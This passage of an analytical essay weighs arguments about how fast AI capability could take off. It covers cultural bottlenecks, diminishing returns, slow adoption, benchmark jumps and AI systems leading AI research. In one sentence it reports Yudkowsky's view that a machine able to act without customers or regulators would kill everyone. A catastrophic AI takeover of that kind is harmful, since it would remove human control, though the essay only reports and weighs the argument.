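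Ngo also doubted that engineers always find what they are looking for. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of early versions. If a neglected idea works better on larger computers, people who find it ten years late will get a bigger jump than they would have had at the start. Engineers also train machines on whatever they can measure, so the machines may not develop quite the abilities the engineers wanted.

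A defender of Christiano could reply that engineers can keep an improvement they don't understand, as long as they notice that it makes the machine more useful. Natural selection would lose a habit that helped the group but not the individual, while a company would keep the equivalent in a machine and sell it. This is a good reply to the worry about poor understanding, but it doesn't help if the most useful change shows no benefit until several others are in place.

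### A gain that machines already have

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, attributes the human jump to escaping a bottleneck that machines never had. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns dies with it, and only genes carry information to the next generation. Once people could pass on some of what they had learned, knowledge accumulated at the speed of learning instead of the speed of evolution.

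He estimates the difference by assuming that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The estimate depends on one adjustment in a brain being worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection, which nobody can measure. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, culture still advances a thousand times as fast.

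Engineers put most of their computing power into a few large models that learn from text people have accumulated over thousands of years, rather than training millions of small models for a lifetime each and then throwing away what they have learned. Even if each model perfectly inherited what the previous one had learned, it would gain little. If each new model uses ten times as much computing power as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11 percent as much as the latest. Pope concludes that the human jump gives us no reason to expect a similar one in machines.

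Pope's explanation fits well with Henrich's view of human evolution and with the finding that toddlers matched chimpanzees on physical tasks but far surpassed them on social ones. It also fits the timing of the human jump, which was sudden only by the standards of evolution, since farming began long after cumulative culture did.

One reply is Yudkowsky's point about chimpanzees and linear algebra, that having access to knowledge is different from being able to use it. A machine trained on all of that text might still use it poorly, then suddenly use it much better after a change in design.

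Machines may also have a bottleneck. In slides on the spread of AI, Narayanan writes that learning from the internet is over and that AI now needs to learn by doing. If thousands of copies of a machine could pool what each had learned at work, they might gain something like what our ancestors gained from culture. Pope allows for two other routes to a fast takeoff, in which machines help with AI research or seek new training data for themselves. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human transition, and thinks we should judge them by experiments on machines instead of analogy with apes.

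### Is intelligence in the brain or in civilisation?

Even a jump in ability might not have much effect on technology. Chollet argued this in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. A gifted person 10,000 years ago, he wrote, probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few intellectual challenges. He concluded that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, tools, institutions and other people. He argued that if brains were what held us back, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that nobody else could, and he sees no sign that they do. He thinks no individual can build a machine more intelligent than a person, though civilisation may, and that the same limit will apply to each machine.

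In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky asked why Chollet's argument would not also rule out humans. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't limit what humans can do, and he argued that the cleverest human is likewise a poor guide to what a machine could do. All people have brains of about the same size and design. If a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, so natural selection could hardly build such an ability in just a few people.

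They also disagreed about whether general intelligence exists. Chollet cited a theorem that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered with a simple rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the chance of another head as

(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 67 percent after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule learns the bias of any coin, so it is more general than one that always predicts 73 percent. It would be useless if every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, but the real world has patterns. In the same practical sense, people are more general than octopuses, since they have worked on the Moon as well as on Earth. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument in this exchange, but it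 doesn't settle how much technology a more general mind would produce.

His best evidence on that point is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries. So a single system can sometimes outdo a civilisation's accumulated knowledge. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because its rules are complete and a computer can play millions of games without any physical experiments. A new drug has to be tested in living bodies, which don't respond any sooner when the researcher thinks faster.

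He also cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together on an online forum. The match is good evidence that adding minds can be inefficient when they communicate slowly. But Kasparov had learned from the same chess tradition as his opponents, so his win is weaker evidence that a mind can do without a tradition.

### How much of the work is thinking?

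Chollet claimed that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times as fast while their computers ran at the same speed as before. Yudkowsky guessed that progress might then be 50 times as fast.

That guess depends on how much of the work is thinking. If a fraction *p* of the time goes on a task that becomes *k* times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by

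1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

| Share of the time spent thinking | Overall speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|
| 98% | 48-fold |
| 80% | 5-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold |
| 25% | 1.3-fold |

Yudkowsky's 50-fold guess therefore amounts to assuming that thinking takes up about 98 percent of researchers' time. If it takes up half, even infinitely fast thinking could only double the pace. People would reorganise their work to avoid the slow parts, as Yudkowsky expects intelligent agents to do, so the table's figures are too low for the long run. But a forecaster can't choose between twofold and 50-fold without looking closely at how researchers spend their time.

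In a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet took a more moderate position than his essay's title suggests. He agreed that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving and that self-improving systems exist, but he objected that when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. The essay had claimed that science advances at a roughly constant rate, with physics making no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than in the 50 years before.

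Yudkowsky broadly accepted this for recent science but blamed bureaucracy, and pointed to the world economy's exponential growth as proof that feedback can overcome bottlenecks. The economy is a fair counterexample to a claim that feedback never produces exponential growth. But the number of people and researchers was also growing, so it doesn't establish that better minds would have produced the same growth without an increase in their number.

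### Slow adoption

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may eventually transform the economy, as electricity did, but expect this to take decades. They distinguish three processes that run at different speeds:

1. Researchers develop new methods.
2. Companies turn the methods into products that people can rely on.
3. Organisations adopt the products and change how they work.

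A hospital that buys a program for reading scans still has to check its mistakes, retrain staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible when it is wrong. A cleverer program would shorten some of these steps, but staff would still need time to change their habits. In early figures given by Narayanan, about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percent, consistent with people getting a quarter more done in those hours.

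He adds that slow adoption also slows invention. A self-driving car can learn to handle rare situations only by driving on real roads, but it can't drive widely until it handles them fairly well. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines a similar objection, that machines would need millions of examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

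Yudkowsky agrees with much of this account of adoption. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says that cutting the time to design a vaccine from a day to an hour would bring little benefit, because testing and regulation would take just as long. He expects ordinary economic growth to continue until a machine can act without waiting for customers or regulators, at which point he thinks everyone dies. Both sides therefore predict slow adoption for now, so seeing it can be evidence against forecasters who expect an early economic boom, but is little evidence against Yudkowsky.

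Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to describe that later stage. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their work, notes that they exclude superintelligent AI from their account of how people and machines will divide the work, and that they consider the idea incoherent as usually presented. They also recognise that someone who wants to do harm does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a new tool. Their argument is strongest for machines that companies have to sell to cautious customers, and much weaker for machines that work inside the laboratory that built them.

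### Larger societies of minds

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in 2026 that earlier leaps in intelligence were social, and came when language, writing and institutions let minds form larger and better-organised groups, not when individual brains improved. They expect the next leap to come from societies of people and machines instead of one enormous mind. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly complain that writers on advanced AI treat it as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions.

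This social explanation of past gains fits the rise of cities and writing well, but it is also compatible with very rapid change. If groups of minds drove earlier progress, groups of machines might speed it up, since people can copy a machine far faster than they can raise a child.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make that case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They observe that human research grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the amount of thinking machines can do has been growing more than 500 times as fast, or about 25-fold a year. This growth hardly matters while machines contribute little to research. But if their contribution reached 1 percent of all human research, then at the same growth rate it would equal 25 percent after another year, more than six times the human total after two years, and more than 150 times after three. MacAskill and Moorhouse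 think this could bring a century of technological progress in a decade or less.

This forecast doesn't need any machine to be more able than a good human researcher, so the conclusion of the constant-brain argument can't undermine it. It relies on the link between the number of minds and the pace of invention in Kremer's model. That link is weaker when the minds are all alike. If ten people each have an independent 20 percent chance of solving a problem, at least one of them will probably solve it, as in the earlier example of simultaneous inventions. If ten copies of a machine each have the same 20 percent chance but all succeed or fail together, the chance that any of them solves it is still 20 percent. Engineers can give the copies different instructions or information, so machines probably fall between these two cases.

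### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such growth could last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that growth eventually runs into physical limits. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also notes that in chess, Go and weather forecasting, people have needed exponentially more computing power for roughly steady gains.

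*Lossy self-improvement* raises a similar problem within AI companies. As they put more computers and more machine researchers on a problem, more of the work gets repeated or wasted. The post cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

Whether diminishing returns would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose machines do all the research on their own software, using a fixed number of computers, and the first doubling of their ability takes 12 months. They can then do twice as much research a month. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the one before, the second takes 9 months, the third takes just under 7, and progress accelerates. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and progress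 slows down. Progress slows only if the research needed more than doubles each time. Thorstad's evidence shows that research gets harder, which both cases assume, but not that it gets harder that quickly.

His objections are also much stronger against endless acceleration than against one large burst. The 18-fold rise in chip researchers took about 40 years. If machine research grew 25-fold in a year, it would more than offset those 40 years of rising difficulty within that year, at least for work that many researchers can do at once. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, and the burst would fade once computers stopped multiplying, but a century of progress might already have happened by then.

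### What capable machines have changed so far

FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how quickly machines can improve. When Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best machine solved about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

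The two scores come from different versions of the test. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch corrected errors that had affected 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But errors can't explain most of the gain. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect machine would have scored 58 percent, far above 5 percent.

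Business use of AI changed much less than the mathematics scores did. The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). That still means the number of firms using AI grew by more than a fifth. At half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would be using it in under five years. These figures don't measure how much firms use AI or what they use it for.

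Software offers better evidence about the steps between ability and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but raised releases of finished software by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 report on the work. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the other steps took as long as before, the formula for overall speed-up implies that coding was about 36 percent of the work of producing a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by 56 percent. The true share could be different, because programmers may also have been making more changes of less value. The pattern still supports Chollet's point that improving one part of a system moves the bottleneck elsewhere.

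Demonstrations by AI companies can make machines look more capable than they are. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, that Google did not release the code, and that it did not report any check for copying from public examples. They accept that evidence is growing that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no help. Overstated claims therefore explain part of the apparent gap between what machines can do and what they have changed, though the FrontierMath scores are hard to dismiss in this way.

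### Machines that help to build machines

Slow adoption should matter least inside AI companies, which have the newest AI systems and strong reasons to use them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, still supervised by people, was leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

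The fact that the pace has not doubled is weaker evidence against the feedback loop than it seems. If the 26 percent of the work that Claude led had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, the whole would have gone only 35 percent faster. Doubling the pace this way would require machines to finish half of the work instantly. The 35 percent estimate could be too low if Claude also did useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, or too high if people spent a lot of time correcting Claude's work. The 26 percent is itself uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Claude could lead a piece of work without finishing it any faster.

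Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) judged that the feedback loops in AI development were not yet self-sustaining. Yudkowsky uses nuclear reactors to explain why this could change with little warning. If each neutron in a reactor produces 0.999 new neutrons on average, the reaction dies out, and if each produces 1.001, it grows. After 100 steps the two reactions are still close in size, at about 90 and 110 percent of where they started. After 10,000 steps, the first has almost vanished and the second is about 22,000 times its starting size.

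The human example shows that a feedback loop can be close to self-sustaining without producing dramatic acceleration, so the lack of acceleration is poor evidence of how far away the threshold is. The example does not show that machines are about to cross it. Feedback in AI could also stay just below the threshold for years, since each improvement may become harder to make.

### What a few months of data can show

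These series are long enough to refute some extreme claims. They show that machine ability at a difficult intellectual task can rise enormously within 14 months, so such progress doesn't have to take decades. They also show that large gains in ability don't always produce equally large gains in output within a year or so, even in software, where machines are especially capable.

We can learn much less from the FrontierMath scores about whether progress is sudden or steady. We have scores only for the start and end of the period, and these would be the same whether machines improved a little every month or made all their progress in one. Even steady improvement can look abrupt on a test like this if most of the problems are about equally hard, because a small improvement then takes a machine from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them. Christiano's prediction is also about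 usefulness, which a mathematics test measures only in part.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against reading too much into a single result. They find it strange that more people took an interest in their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 proved disappointing. If one release can change someone's mind about the whole future of AI, they argue, that person's evidence was probably poor to begin with. The same caution applies to people who changed their minds in the other direction because of a high score in mathematics.

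None of these figures separates the effect of better minds from the effect of more minds. Between 2025 and 2026, the machines became more able, and at the same time companies ran many more copies of them and people learned to use them better. The effects of growing brains, populations and knowledge are similarly hard to separate in human prehistory. With machines, unlike early humans, researchers could run an experiment to separate them, giving an older and a newer model the same tools, number of copies and research problems, and measuring how much faster the newer one makes progress.
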